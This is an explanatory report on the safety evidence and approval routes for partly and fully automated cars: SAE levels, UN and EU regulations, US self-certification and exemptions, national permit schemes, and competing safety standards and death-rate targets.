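# Safety evidence for approving cars that drive without continuous human attention

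## Levels of driving automation and the two ways of approving cars

Driving automation is the use of hardware and software to do part or all of the driving continuously, rather than only for a moment in an emergency. Many carmakers sell systems that steer, brake and accelerate while a driver supervises. A few companies run taxis with nobody at the wheel, but in March 2026 the American public could not yet buy a fully autonomous car (Spotlight PA, 2026). Cars whose driver may look away for part of the journey fall between these two. Regulators have to decide which of these cars may use public roads, and the evidence they need depends first on whether the human or the machine is responsible for watching the road.

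### A stopped car at night

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A Chevrolet approaching from behind changed lanes just in time, but the Ford Mustang Mach-E following it hit the Honda at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was using BlueCruise, a system that steers and controls speed and lets the driver take both hands off the wheel. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), investigators found no record that either the driver or the system braked or steered before the impact.

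The usual way to decide who should have noticed the Honda is to use the six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5, in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. The levels start from the driving task, which is everything a driver does in real time: steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It does not include choosing the destination. At Level 0 the human does the whole task, and at Level 1 the system takes over either steering or speed control.

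At Level 2 the system controls both steering and speed, but the driver must notice the Honda. SAE International assumes that a Level 2 system will fail to recognise some objects and events, even if it brakes for slower traffic most of the time. The driver therefore has to keep watch throughout and correct the system without waiting for a warning. These duties are the same with a hands-off system like BlueCruise as with a hands-on one, though a hands-off system checks on the driver differently, typically with a camera pointed at the face.

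At Level 3, the system must detect the Honda and brake or steer around it. The driver may look away but must remain able to respond to a request to intervene. SAE International compares this to noticing a fire alarm without having monitored it. At Level 4, the system has the same task, but nobody has to be ready to intervene, so the person in the driver's seat counts as a passenger and may sleep.

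The Ford had automatic emergency braking, which SAE International excludes from its levels of driving automation because it acts only for a moment. But the NTSB concluded that the Ford's collision-avoidance systems probably could not handle approaching a stationary vehicle at motorway speed in the dark.

Suppose a manufacturer designs a Level 3 system for motorways, by day and night, in dry weather, at up to 130 km/h. Those conditions are its operational design domain. The Honda is inside the domain, so the system must deal with it. If heavy rain sets in, the car is about to leave the domain, so the system issues a takeover request, a demand that the human resume driving. SAE International expects a Level 3 system to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request.

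At the Ford's speed, a car covers about 33 metres every second, so it would travel about 167 metres during a takeover request that gives the human five seconds to respond. A Level 3 system that first detected the Honda at 100 metres could not hand over control in time. Its manufacturer therefore has to show that the car can brake for stopped vehicles by itself, without relying on a takeover request.

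If the system cannot continue and nobody takes over, the car should reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped state. (Amendments to the draft UN rules, as listed by GlobalAutoRegs, use the variant "mitigated risk condition".) A Level 4 system must always be able to reach this state unaided. A Level 3 system may be able to in some circumstances, such as when there is a clear hard shoulder, but SAE International leaves the human responsible for doing so. A car that stops in its own lane can satisfy the definition, which does not require pulling off the road. It is then in much the same position as the Honda.

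Level 5 is Level 4 without a limited domain, so the system can drive on any road and in any conditions a typically skilled human could manage.

### Levels as a division of duties

SAE International calls its levels of driving automation "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that a higher level is not necessarily better than a lower one. Driverless shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have been Level 4 for decades, because the track keeps out nearly everything difficult. A Level 3 system that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build. A level therefore means little without a stated operational design domain.

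According to SAE International, no set of tests could conclusively establish a system's level of automation, because the level reflects what the manufacturer designed the system to do and what it tells users to expect. For example, a Level 3 user who falls asleep is still formally the person who must respond to a takeover request. A prototype robotaxi with a safety driver on board is still Level 4 if its manufacturer intends the finished product to run without one.

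Awkwardly for an assessor, the manufacturer chooses what it will have to prove when it chooses the level. At Level 2, it has to show that the car and an attentive driver are safe together. From Level 3 upwards, it has to show that the car is safe while nobody is watching, which is a much larger claim, even if the cameras, computers and most of the software are the same in both products.

The trade press calls the most capable supervised systems "Level 2++". SAE International allows no intermediate levels, so these are Level 2 systems and their drivers have all the duties of a Level 2 driver.

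### Where the law draws the line

The law in much of the world follows the same division. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts vehicle rule-making for countries well beyond Europe, covers Level 2 in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) as "driver control assistance systems". These systems assist the driver but never replace them, and the driver remains responsible throughout. Only an automated driving system (Level 3 or above) may let the driver disengage from driving, because only such a system can, by definition, handle every situation reasonably expected within its domain.

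On paper, there is no category between driver assistance and automated driving. If a car needs a human's attention, it counts as driver assistance, and the human is responsible for what it does. Otherwise, it is an automated driving system and has to qualify as one.

In practice, drivers' attention lapses when a system handles nearly everything and leaves them with nothing to do for long stretches. UNECE acknowledges in the introduction to its regulation that the better the system, the more likely drivers are to trust it and the less they supervise it, to the point of mistaking it for full automation. It also acknowledges that monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement, such as eyes off the road, but cannot directly assess whether the driver is thinking about driving.

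The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels group that campaigns for road safety, thinks this undermines the whole category. Its *UNECE talks could accelerate “Level 2++” driving in Europe* (2026) describes a "grey zone" in which two cars may look almost identical to the people driving them, although the driver is fully responsible in one and the system is responsible in the other. A second ETSC briefing, *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door*, describes the result as an "automation paradox", in which more capable systems turn drivers into passive supervisors, a job that humans do badly.

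RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, takes a more favourable view. It approved Tesla's FSD Supervised, a hands-off Level 2 system, arguing that strict and continuous monitoring of the driver makes the system safer than other driver assistance systems.

The San Antonio crash is fairly clear evidence that the lapse happens. The NTSB found that the infotainment system had distracted the Ford's driver, who relied too heavily on the automation. (The Honda's driver was drunk, which may explain why the Honda was stopped there, but not why the Ford failed to stop.) The second crash in the same investigation, in Philadelphia eight days later, is weaker evidence about automation. The driver was going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, and two people died. The NTSB blamed alcohol, possibly cannabis and probable phone use, along with overreliance on the system. A driver in that state might have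 crashed any car. The two crashes also can't show how often the lapse happens.

### Type approval and self-certification

Before a new car model reaches the public, someone has to declare that it meets the rules. The two main arrangements differ in who makes that declaration and when.

Under type approval, which the European Union and many other countries use, a public authority must approve a type of car before it can be sold. The procedure in UNECE's Level 2 regulation is typical. The manufacturer applies to an approval authority and submits documents describing the system's design, along with a vehicle representative of the type. The authority, or a technical service (a test organisation that it designates), audits the documents and tests the car on a track and on public roads. If the type meets the requirements, the authority grants a numbered approval, and the manufacturer may then build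 and sell any number of cars of that type. The Dutch approval authority, RDW, alone issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for whole vehicles and components.

The United States relies on self-certification. Its federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), writes safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet all that apply. NHTSA's *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026), a handbook for new manufacturers, explains that the agency does not issue approvals or certify vehicles. The law requires manufacturers to exercise "reasonable care" in certifying but does not specify how. The test procedures in the standards govern the agency's own compliance tests, and NHTSA (2020) confirmed that a manufacturer need not even design a vehicle so that those tests can be performed on it.

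NHTSA tests vehicles for compliance afterwards, and has done so since 1968, according to its account of the office responsible. If the agency or the manufacturer finds that a vehicle does not meet a standard or has a safety defect, the manufacturer must notify owners and provide a remedy. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $27,168.

Type approval puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which must convince an authority before it can sell the car. Under self-certification, the manufacturer needs good grounds for its certificate but does not show them to anyone in advance. A regulator with doubts must find that the car is non-compliant or defective, and the car is on sale in the meantime.

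The two approaches differ most where no rule exists yet, as is often the case for new technology. A missing rule tends to keep a product off the market in Europe but allows it in the United States. UNECE wrote its Level 2 regulation partly because the older steering rules did not accommodate many of the newer systems, so manufacturers needed an exemption to get them approved. The United States has no federal performance standards for Level 2 systems, so manufacturers have nothing specific to certify about them, and the government's main remaining tool is to prove a defect. This permits designs like the one the NTSB (2026) described when announcing its findings on the Ford crashes, in which drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking while using hands-free BlueCruise and could set the cruise control as much as 20 mph above the speed limit.

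The American Automotive Policy Council, which represents American carmakers, calls the term "self-certification" misleading because the government writes the rules, tests cars already on sale and requires manufacturers to report problems. The council is right that US manufacturers don't go unchecked, but they can still sell a car before the government has tested it. In Europe, an approval authority can refuse to approve a car before it goes on sale, though much of the evidence it reads comes from the manufacturer and its own tests cover only a small part of what the car will meet on the road.

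### The bodies involved

UNECE works through its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), which dates from 1952 and brings governments and industry together three times a year, according to Highways News' *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN*. Under a 1958 treaty, countries that apply a UN regulation recognise the approvals that others grant under it. The United States has not joined that treaty. WP.29 adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the treaty's members on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. A country can still decline to apply it after that.

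Within the EU, the European Commission writes the detailed type-approval rules and national authorities apply them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), for example, sets requirements for cars that park themselves and lets the approval authority set the pass and fail criteria for the tests. A national authority can also approve a system on its own territory first, as RDW did with Tesla's. Extending that approval to the whole Union takes a majority vote of the member states.

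In the United States, NHTSA writes the federal standards, investigates defects and oversees recalls. The NTSB investigates crashes and makes recommendations, which neither NHTSA nor a carmaker has to follow. The states license drivers and regulate the use of cars on their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has used that power to require permits for testing and deploying driverless cars, so a robotaxi company in San Francisco needs the state's permission in advance.

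Europe has no body like the NTSB specifically to investigate crashes that involve automation. ETSC wants the EU to create an agency that would receive the crash reports, investigate independently and publish its findings.

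## Choosing the approval route and what each route demands

Before an assessor looks at any test results, someone has to determine which rules apply to the car. That depends mainly on whether a human must watch the road and where the manufacturer wants to sell the car. It can also depend on the software, because some newer systems work in ways the rules did not anticipate.

Most approval routes now require a safety management system, meaning the manufacturer's audited processes for finding, reducing and tracking risks over the life of the product. The newest routes also require a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

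| Route | Human's role | Evidence before sale or use | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Watches the road throughout | Design documents, safety management system, track and road tests | National approval authority |
| UN Regulation 157 | May look away, takes over on request | Design documents, safety management system, tests of lane keeping and takeover | National approval authority |
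| UN Regulation 185 (due January 2027) | Takes over on request, or has no role | Safety management system, safety case, simulation and physical tests, monitoring arrangements | National approval authority |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No role while the system drives | Tests, plus documents showing no unreasonable risk | National approval authority |
| EU Article 39 exemption | Depends on the system | Proof of safety at least equal to that of the waived rules | National authority, then the Commission and member states |
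| US self-certification | Any | Grounds for the certificate, which the manufacturer keeps | Manufacturer |
| US exemption | Any; none in Zoox's case | Application for relief from named federal standards | NHTSA |
| California permits | None in driverless service | Separate applications to each agency | DMV, plus the Public Utilities Commission for passenger services |

### Driver assistance under Regulation 171

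In countries that apply UN rules, a system that needs a supervising driver is approved under Regulation 171. UNECE's forum adopted the regulation in March 2024 and it took effect at the end of that September, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New DCAS regulation adopted by UNECE* (2025). Governments have since widened it in stages, each with its own "series of amendments". An approval relates to a particular series, so the assessor has to know which one the manufacturer is using.

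The United Nations (2025) notified the countries applying the regulation that one round of amendments became binding on 26 September 2025, after none of them had objected. By November, BMW had become the first manufacturer in Germany to win approval under the regulation for a hands-off system, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025).

The forum adopted the next stage, the 02 series, in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The 02 series lets a car start a manoeuvre such as overtaking without waiting for the driver to confirm. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel during the manoeuvre on motorways, but must keep them on it on other roads, including city streets, as ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) explains.

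The manufacturer must supply more evidence to gain these freedoms. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists a comprehensive safety management system, validation by several methods including physical tests, and stronger monitoring of whether the driver has disengaged. After approval, the manufacturer must report safety-critical occurrences to the authority and send periodic reports with specified data. The amendments also make explicit that the system may operate only while a driver is in control.

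Germany's approval authority, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), has already approved a system for city streets under Regulation 171 (Ashby, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving*). Mercedes-Benz announced on 20 November 2026 that the system, MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, could follow a whole navigation route under the driver's supervision, turning at junctions and stopping at traffic lights. Mercedes expects the harmonised framework to take effect in January 2027. The first customers should be using the system slightly earlier, because its early-access programme starts in Stuttgart and Munich in December 2026.

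Some governments doubted that the wider rules had enough evidence behind them. When UNECE's working party on automated vehicles, GRVA, discussed the 02 series in January 2026, China's representative asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier series was safe enough, and whether any evaluations or surveys had preceded the new amendments. Norway's representative asked a similar question. The chair of the drafting task force replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies in the previous one.

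That explains why the amendments came so often, but it doesn't answer China's question. A regulator could reasonably want to know how motorway systems had performed before extending the permission to cities. GRVA's chair said he expected the regulation to improve safety and would welcome data from any delegation.

Norway's representative liked the stronger driver monitoring but thought that the extra hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. If Norway is right, manufacturers can now offer much of what an automated car does through an approval route that still relies on a human to catch the mistakes.

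### Eyes-off driving under Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function. The car drives itself on a motorway or similar road, and the driver may look away until the car issues a takeover request. The road must exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier against oncoming traffic. When the regulation took effect in January 2021, it capped the speed at 60 km/h, so in practice the system was useful only in traffic jams. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

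Because the driver might not be watching the road, the manufacturer has to show the authority that the system will stop the vehicle if the driver ignores a takeover request. It also has to show that the system can tell whether the driver is available to take over.

Few products have won approval through this route. The KBA approved Mercedes's Drive Pilot in December 2021 for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, and later raised the limit to 95 km/h. BMW followed in 2024 with an eyes-off option for its 7 Series. Milwaukee Sun's *Mercedes gets approval for assisted driving on city streets* described Drive Pilot in November 2026 as a system that Mercedes "already offers". This is a passing remark in an article about another product, so it is weak evidence that buyers could still order Drive Pilot on a new car.

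Mercedes's two approvals show what a manufacturer gives up with each route. Drive Pilot lets the driver look away, but only in a narrow range of conditions. The newer Level 2 system works in far more places, but the driver must always watch the road.

### Regulation 185 and the global technical regulation

Regulation 185 is the first UN regulation for automated driving systems in general, and it covers much more than lane keeping on motorways. GlobalAutoRegs lists its scope as vehicle categories M1 to M3, N1 to N3, L6 and L7, which include cars, buses, vans, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles. The regulation can cover a Level 3 car that prompts its driver to take over or a robotaxi with no driver's seat.

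UNECE's forum voted on the rules twice on 24 June 2026 because they had to go into two separate treaties. One vote produced Regulation 185 under the 1958 agreement. More than half of that agreement's 62 parties took part, and all those taking part voted in favour, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). In the other vote, 13 countries, including the United States, Canada and China, added the same requirements to a 1998 agreement as a global technical regulation. Only the 1958 agreement obliges countries to recognise each other's approvals.

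Regulation 185 was still a draft in early December 2026 because the period for objections runs until the end of January 2027. GRVA's secretary also told AFP to expect the rules to enter into force in January 2027. UN News and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) both expected a much earlier date, about a month after adoption, but the United Nations treaty notification is the better authority. No manufacturer can hold an approval under the regulation until it enters into force.

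An applicant will need a safety management system, a safety case, arrangements for monitoring the cars in use, and evidence from simulation, track tests and road tests. The vehicle must also carry a recorder for safety-relevant data. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

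The draft global technical regulation requires that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision", as quoted by the law firm Sidley in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, but it sets no objective numerical threshold for meeting that requirement. The assessor therefore has to judge whether the manufacturer's argument is good enough, and can't measure compliance as one might measure a braking distance.

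Under the 1958 agreement, many countries then accept one authority's judgement. Switzerland's representative asked GRVA whether the requirements on an authority's competence would also apply to authorities that receive another country's approval. The British representative answered that they would apply only to the authority granting it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). This makes sense, since the receiving country does not repeat the assessment. But a manufacturer can choose where to apply, so a lenient or inexperienced authority could accept a poorly argued safety case on behalf of all these countries.

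The forum also had to deal with older rules written for vehicles with a driver. A regulation on brakes, for example, might be worded for a car with a pedal. GlobalAutoRegs counts 92 amendments at the June session that adapted existing UN regulations to automated driving. With these in place, a manufacturer can seek approval for a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals.

### The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles

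In August 2022, without waiting for UN rules, the EU adopted Regulation 2022/1426, which provides for type approval of fully automated vehicles such as driverless shuttles and robotaxis. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that run between fixed hubs, and cars that park themselves in designated facilities. It does not cover a private car whose driver may look away on the motorway but must take over on request.

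The regulation sets performance requirements and tests, but lawmakers did not think these would be enough for such complex systems. According to the recitals, the manufacturer must also supply documentation demonstrating that the system poses no unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users. The approval authority therefore has to assess both how the vehicle behaves in the tests and the manufacturer's reasons for thinking that it will behave the same way outside them.

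### Exemptions for new technology

Sometimes the rules cover a car's category but do not fit its technology. In the June 2026 presentation *ADAS L2 developments*, Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) of the Dutch authority RDW gave end-to-end driving systems as the main example. Such a system is one large machine-learning model that turns sensor data into the commands that move the car. More traditional designs sense, plan and act in separate stages.

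If a regulation sets a fixed limit on how a car may change lanes, engineers can write that limit into the planning stage of a traditional design. An end-to-end model has no separate planning stage. According to Gouweleeuw and Mostert, binding such systems to specific limits is sometimes impractical, and traditional tests have repeatability problems.

Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's main type-approval law, allows an exemption on three conditions:

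1. The application explains why the new technology is incompatible with one or more existing rules.
2. It describes the safety and environmental implications, and the measures that ensure protection at least equivalent to that of the requirements from which the manufacturer wants an exemption.
3. It presents test descriptions and results proving that equivalence.

The second condition compares the car with the requirement that the authority would waive, not with the average human driver. If the requirement is that a driver confirms each lane change, the manufacturer has to show that whatever replaces the confirmation gives at least as much protection. Good overall crash statistics might support that claim but would not establish it, because the car could be crashing rarely for some unrelated reason.

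RDW first checks the technology against the current rules and defines each exemption the technology needs. The rest of the regulation still applies. RDW then assesses the manufacturer's data, studies and test reports, and verifies them by checking the simulation tools and testing on tracks and public roads. A Level 2 system approved under Article 39 remains Level 2, so the driver must still supervise it.

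The first approval is provisional and covers only the country that grants it, although other member states may choose to accept it. It extends across the EU only if the European Commission authorises it, after a committee of member states votes by qualified majority. A qualified majority requires at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Because the threshold counts all member states, an abstention has much the same effect as a vote against. If the Commission refuses, the authority that granted the provisional approval must revoke it six months later.

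Tesla's supervised system is at this stage. The member states are due to vote on it on 15 December 2026, and a French official said France would support it, according to AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026).

Under Article 40, an exemption also leads the EU to consider new or amended rules as a more permanent way to accommodate the technology. In the meantime, RDW monitors each exemption separately and assesses whether software updates affect it.

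### What the US government examines, and when

Because US manufacturers certify their own cars, much depends on how they read the rules. Two vehicles without steering wheels or pedals show this.

Zoox, a robotaxi company that Amazon owns, asked for permission to operate a vehicle that seats up to four passengers facing one another and can drive in either direction. In August 2025 NHTSA gave it an exemption to carry passengers for research and demonstration, but not to charge them. On 30 July 2026 Zoox announced a commercial exemption from eight federal safety standards, including those on windscreen defrosting and brakes (Walford, 2026, *NHTSA Exempts Zoox for Driver-free & Steering-Wheel-Free Paid Rides*). The exemption allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, under enhanced NHTSA oversight.

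Tesla certified the Cybercab without an exemption. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, and told NHTSA that they complied with all "applicable" federal standards. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency is examining the process and technical data behind the certification, and how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards did not apply to the Cybercab.

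The approval route depends on how "applicable" is read. A standard for mirrors or brake pedals could require every car to have them, or it could regulate them only on cars that do. If every car must have them, a Cybercab needs an exemption, which caps the number of vehicles; otherwise, Tesla can certify the car and build as many as it likes. NHTSA said the audit covered about 1,000 vehicles.

NHTSA had already spent years on this problem. *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes the agency's evaluation of how 81 federal standards apply to innovative designs, especially vehicles with automated driving systems. According to *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* (Popa, 2026), NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, has questioned whether driverless cars should still need manual controls. The UN has amended its old rules in advance, while NHTSA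 is checking the Cybercab manufacturer's interpretation of US rules after passengers have started to ride.

Neither the exemption nor the certificate shows that the software drives well. The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving, so a vehicle could meet every standard on brakes, lights and crash protection and still handle junctions badly. Waymo's robotaxis keep their steering wheels and pedals, and the company has not needed an exemption like Zoox's.

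The US vote for the global technical regulation did not create a federal requirement for a safety case. That would take a new law or rule. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to start a national process to incorporate all or part of the regulation, and to notify the forum in writing if it can't. Sidley thought the United States would "almost certainly" not write the text into its regulations. One likely obstacle is that federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, whereas a safety case leaves much more to judgement.

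In Congress, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. The bill would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aims to replace the various state rules with a federal framework. In July, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million partnership with a consortium affiliated with SAE International to speed up work on the first performance standards.

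### California's permits

For now, a company that wants to run robotaxis may need permission from the state instead. California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering the vehicles to the public outside a test programme. To carry passengers, a company also needs authority from the California Public Utilities Commission, which distinguishes pilot services from deployment and does not allow fares in pilots.

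Zoox has to go through these steps despite its federal exemption. Walford reported that by July 2026 it had been giving free rides in San Francisco for months, but still needed driverless deployment permits from both agencies before it could charge passengers. In Las Vegas, it planned to start charging the following month.

The federal exemption covered equipment that Zoox's vehicle lacks. California's DMV can ask how the vehicle drives, including about its operational design domain and the company's plan for working with police and fire crews. A single state may therefore scrutinize a robotaxi's driving more closely than the federal government does.

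### Britain, China and Japan

Britain has passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 but has not yet brought the whole scheme into operation. Under the Act, a manufacturer will need ministerial authorisation for a car to count as self-driving, in addition to ordinary vehicle approval. The car must be able to drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. Ministers must publish safety principles, which must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

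A company will be legally answerable for how each authorised car drives. A person in the driver's seat will be immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the system is in control, but may have to respond to a takeover request. The government has aimed to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027. It planned to open a separate permit scheme for automated passenger services in spring 2026.

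China helped to draft the global technical regulation and is writing a stricter national version. By June 2026 its industry ministry had finished drafting a mandatory standard for automated driving systems and was putting it through approval, according to Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026). The standard has separate, more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4, and provisions on training users and preventing misuse. It also adds a uniform set of test scenarios. These should make it easier for Chinese assessors to compare manufacturers' results, but manufacturers can also optimise for them.

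Until the standard takes effect, China is admitting automated cars through pilot programmes. In December 2025 the ministry approved its first two Level 3 models, one from Changan and one from Arcfox, a brand of the state-owned carmaker BAIC. It restricted both to specified roads and limited the Changan to 50 km/h and the Arcfox to 80 km/h.

Chinese regulators also control driver assistance more tightly than their American counterparts. Tesla launched a city-driving system in China in February 2025 but soon suspended it pending approval. On 4 December 2026 the company announced that it would release an upgrade that can drive through junctions and respond to pedestrians and cyclists, though the driver must still supervise. AsiaOne reported that Tesla had already renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving at the regulators' request. The day before the announcement, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive,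 said the company would probably obtain approval for "Full Self-Driving" in China that month, so the legal significance of the upgrade is not entirely clear.

Japan belongs to the 1958 agreement and was an early adopter of Level 3. Amendments to its Road Transport Vehicle Act brought automated driving equipment under national safety standards in April 2020. The transport ministry approved Honda's traffic-jam system that November, before Regulation 157 took effect, and Honda leased out 100 cars equipped with it from March 2021. Since April 2023, operators of driverless services have needed a permit from the public safety commission of the prefecture where the vehicles will run, in addition to the ministry's approval of the vehicle.

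## Setting the required level of safety

Before looking at a manufacturer's results, an assessor has to decide how safe the car must be. The same results can pass one standard and fail another, so a manufacturer that chose its standard afterwards could pick one its car already met.

Regulators mainly use four standards, which they often combine: the absence of unreasonable risk, the competent and careful human driver, a positive risk balance, and safety at least equal to what a waived rule would provide.

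### What the four standards require

The phrase "unreasonable risk" comes partly from American law. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) pointed out to NHTSA that it appears in the statutory definition of motor vehicle safety, and that the agency mostly decides what is unreasonable when it pursues a defect or a breach of a standard. An authority that approves cars in advance needs to know what to compare the risk with.

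*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is "increased compared to a manually driven vehicle in comparable transportation services and situations". A robotaxi should therefore be no more dangerous than a taxi with a driver on the same roads.

The new UN rules also require the absence of unreasonable risk, and add that the system's safety must be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". Section 2 of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets nearly the same test, a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent ...".

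This standard is higher than that of the average driver. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the British government's consultation on the draft principles, explains that the average includes skilled but careless drivers, as well as distracted or drunk ones. Under the draft, any data on human drivers that a manufacturer uses for comparison should sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, pay attention and follow the traffic rules.

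Nobody keeps separate crash statistics for careful drivers. One solution is to model how quickly such a driver would react in a given situation, as UN tests do with a reference driver. Another is to list what careful drivers do and check whether the car does it. RDW has been considering the second method for automated lane keeping. It defines a competent and careful driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for Dutch driving examiners. In May 2026 Britain proposed an addition to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) that would accept either method, as long as the manufacturer explains how it applied the concept of a competent and careful driver.

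The British government prefers to judge how cars behave. It reasons that if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver, the cars will collectively be as safe as such drivers, and the roads will become safer. The first inference is weak. A driving examiner can assume that a person who handles junctions well will also recognise a fallen tree, but a car might handle every junction perfectly and still drive into the tree. Consumer Reports raised the related problem that comparing a car with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria for the comparison.

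A positive risk balance means that automated driving causes less harm overall than human driving would. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving gave this standard its name in 2017, when it called for "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". In addition to the careful-driver standard, section 2 of the British Act has a similar test, under which road safety must be "better as a result of the use of authorised automated vehicles" than it would be without them. A car could meet this test while driving worse than a careful person if it replaced enough bad driving.

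Article 39, the EU's exemption for new technology, requires "at least an equivalent level of safety and environmental protection" to that of the waived rules. The required level of safety is therefore set by those rules, not by how safely a human drives.

### A target in deaths per hour

Of these texts, only the EU regulation gives a number. According to a footnote, 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, "could be considered" for market introduction.

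American statistics use miles, so comparing them with this figure requires an average speed. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) puts the rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. At an average of 30 mph:

- 100 million miles take about 3.33 million hours.
- 1.10 deaths in 3.33 million hours is 3.3 deaths in ten million hours.

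The EU's indicative figure is therefore about 70% below the American death rate. Newer figures for part of 2026 change this comparison little. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter, or 3.0 in ten million hours, though first-quarter rates are usually low. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles, or 3.4 in ten million hours.

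The Commission took its figure from European accident data on buses, coaches, lorries and cars, while the American rate covers all traffic deaths, including those of motorcyclists, in a country with more dangerous roads. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that the EU wants cars three times as safe as the human drivers they replace.

Because the target is set per hour, the number of deaths it allows per mile also depends on the assumed speed. At the EU's figure, a shuttle averaging 15 mph could have one death every 150 million miles, but a motorway car averaging 60 mph could have only one every 600 million miles.

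A low death rate can still mean many deaths when there are many cars. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving ten hours a day, would meet the target with one death about every 2.7 years. A million private cars, each driving itself for an hour a day, could meet the same target with 36 deaths a year.

Manufacturers do not have to use this figure. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), the Commission's non-binding guidance, calls it "merely one example". The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria and may count deaths per kilometre or per trip, or use injuries or collisions instead. But it must show that the car is at least as safe as comparable services. The guidance suggests, for example, comparing shuttles with buses and robotaxis with taxis. The manufacturer must also take account of accident data, careful human driving and the state of the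 art where such information is available.

Meeting the footnote's figure would not prove that a car drives as well as a careful person, because the data behind it cover both good and bad drivers. Ciuffo and colleagues warn that fatal crashes are an especially poor guide, since the people involved in them do not represent careful drivers. They suggest that a manufacturer could compensate by setting a stricter threshold.

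Britain decided against setting a numerical safety target in its draft principles. Trials there will be too small for some years to show whether a car meets a statistical target, and crash rates vary by type of road. Ministers also have to decide whether to authorise a car before it has a crash record. These are good reasons not to make a death rate the only test for approval, but ministers still need one because the Act requires road safety to improve, and they will eventually have to measure whether it has.

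### Three cases that separate the standards

Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, 80 in cars and 20 on foot. If automated cars covered the same miles and killed 20 people in cars and 30 on foot, total deaths would fall by half, but pedestrian deaths would rise by 50%.

The automated cars have a positive risk balance. They probably also avoid unreasonable risk as the EU defines it, because the definition refers to the "overall" level of risk for occupants and other road users. Pedestrians might reasonably object, because they didn't buy the cars and would bear extra risk while the passengers became much safer.

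The sixth principle in the British draft says that self-driving cars should improve safety for all and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". A 50% rise in pedestrian deaths looks like a clear breach, although a manufacturer could argue that a smaller increase is not "disproportionate".

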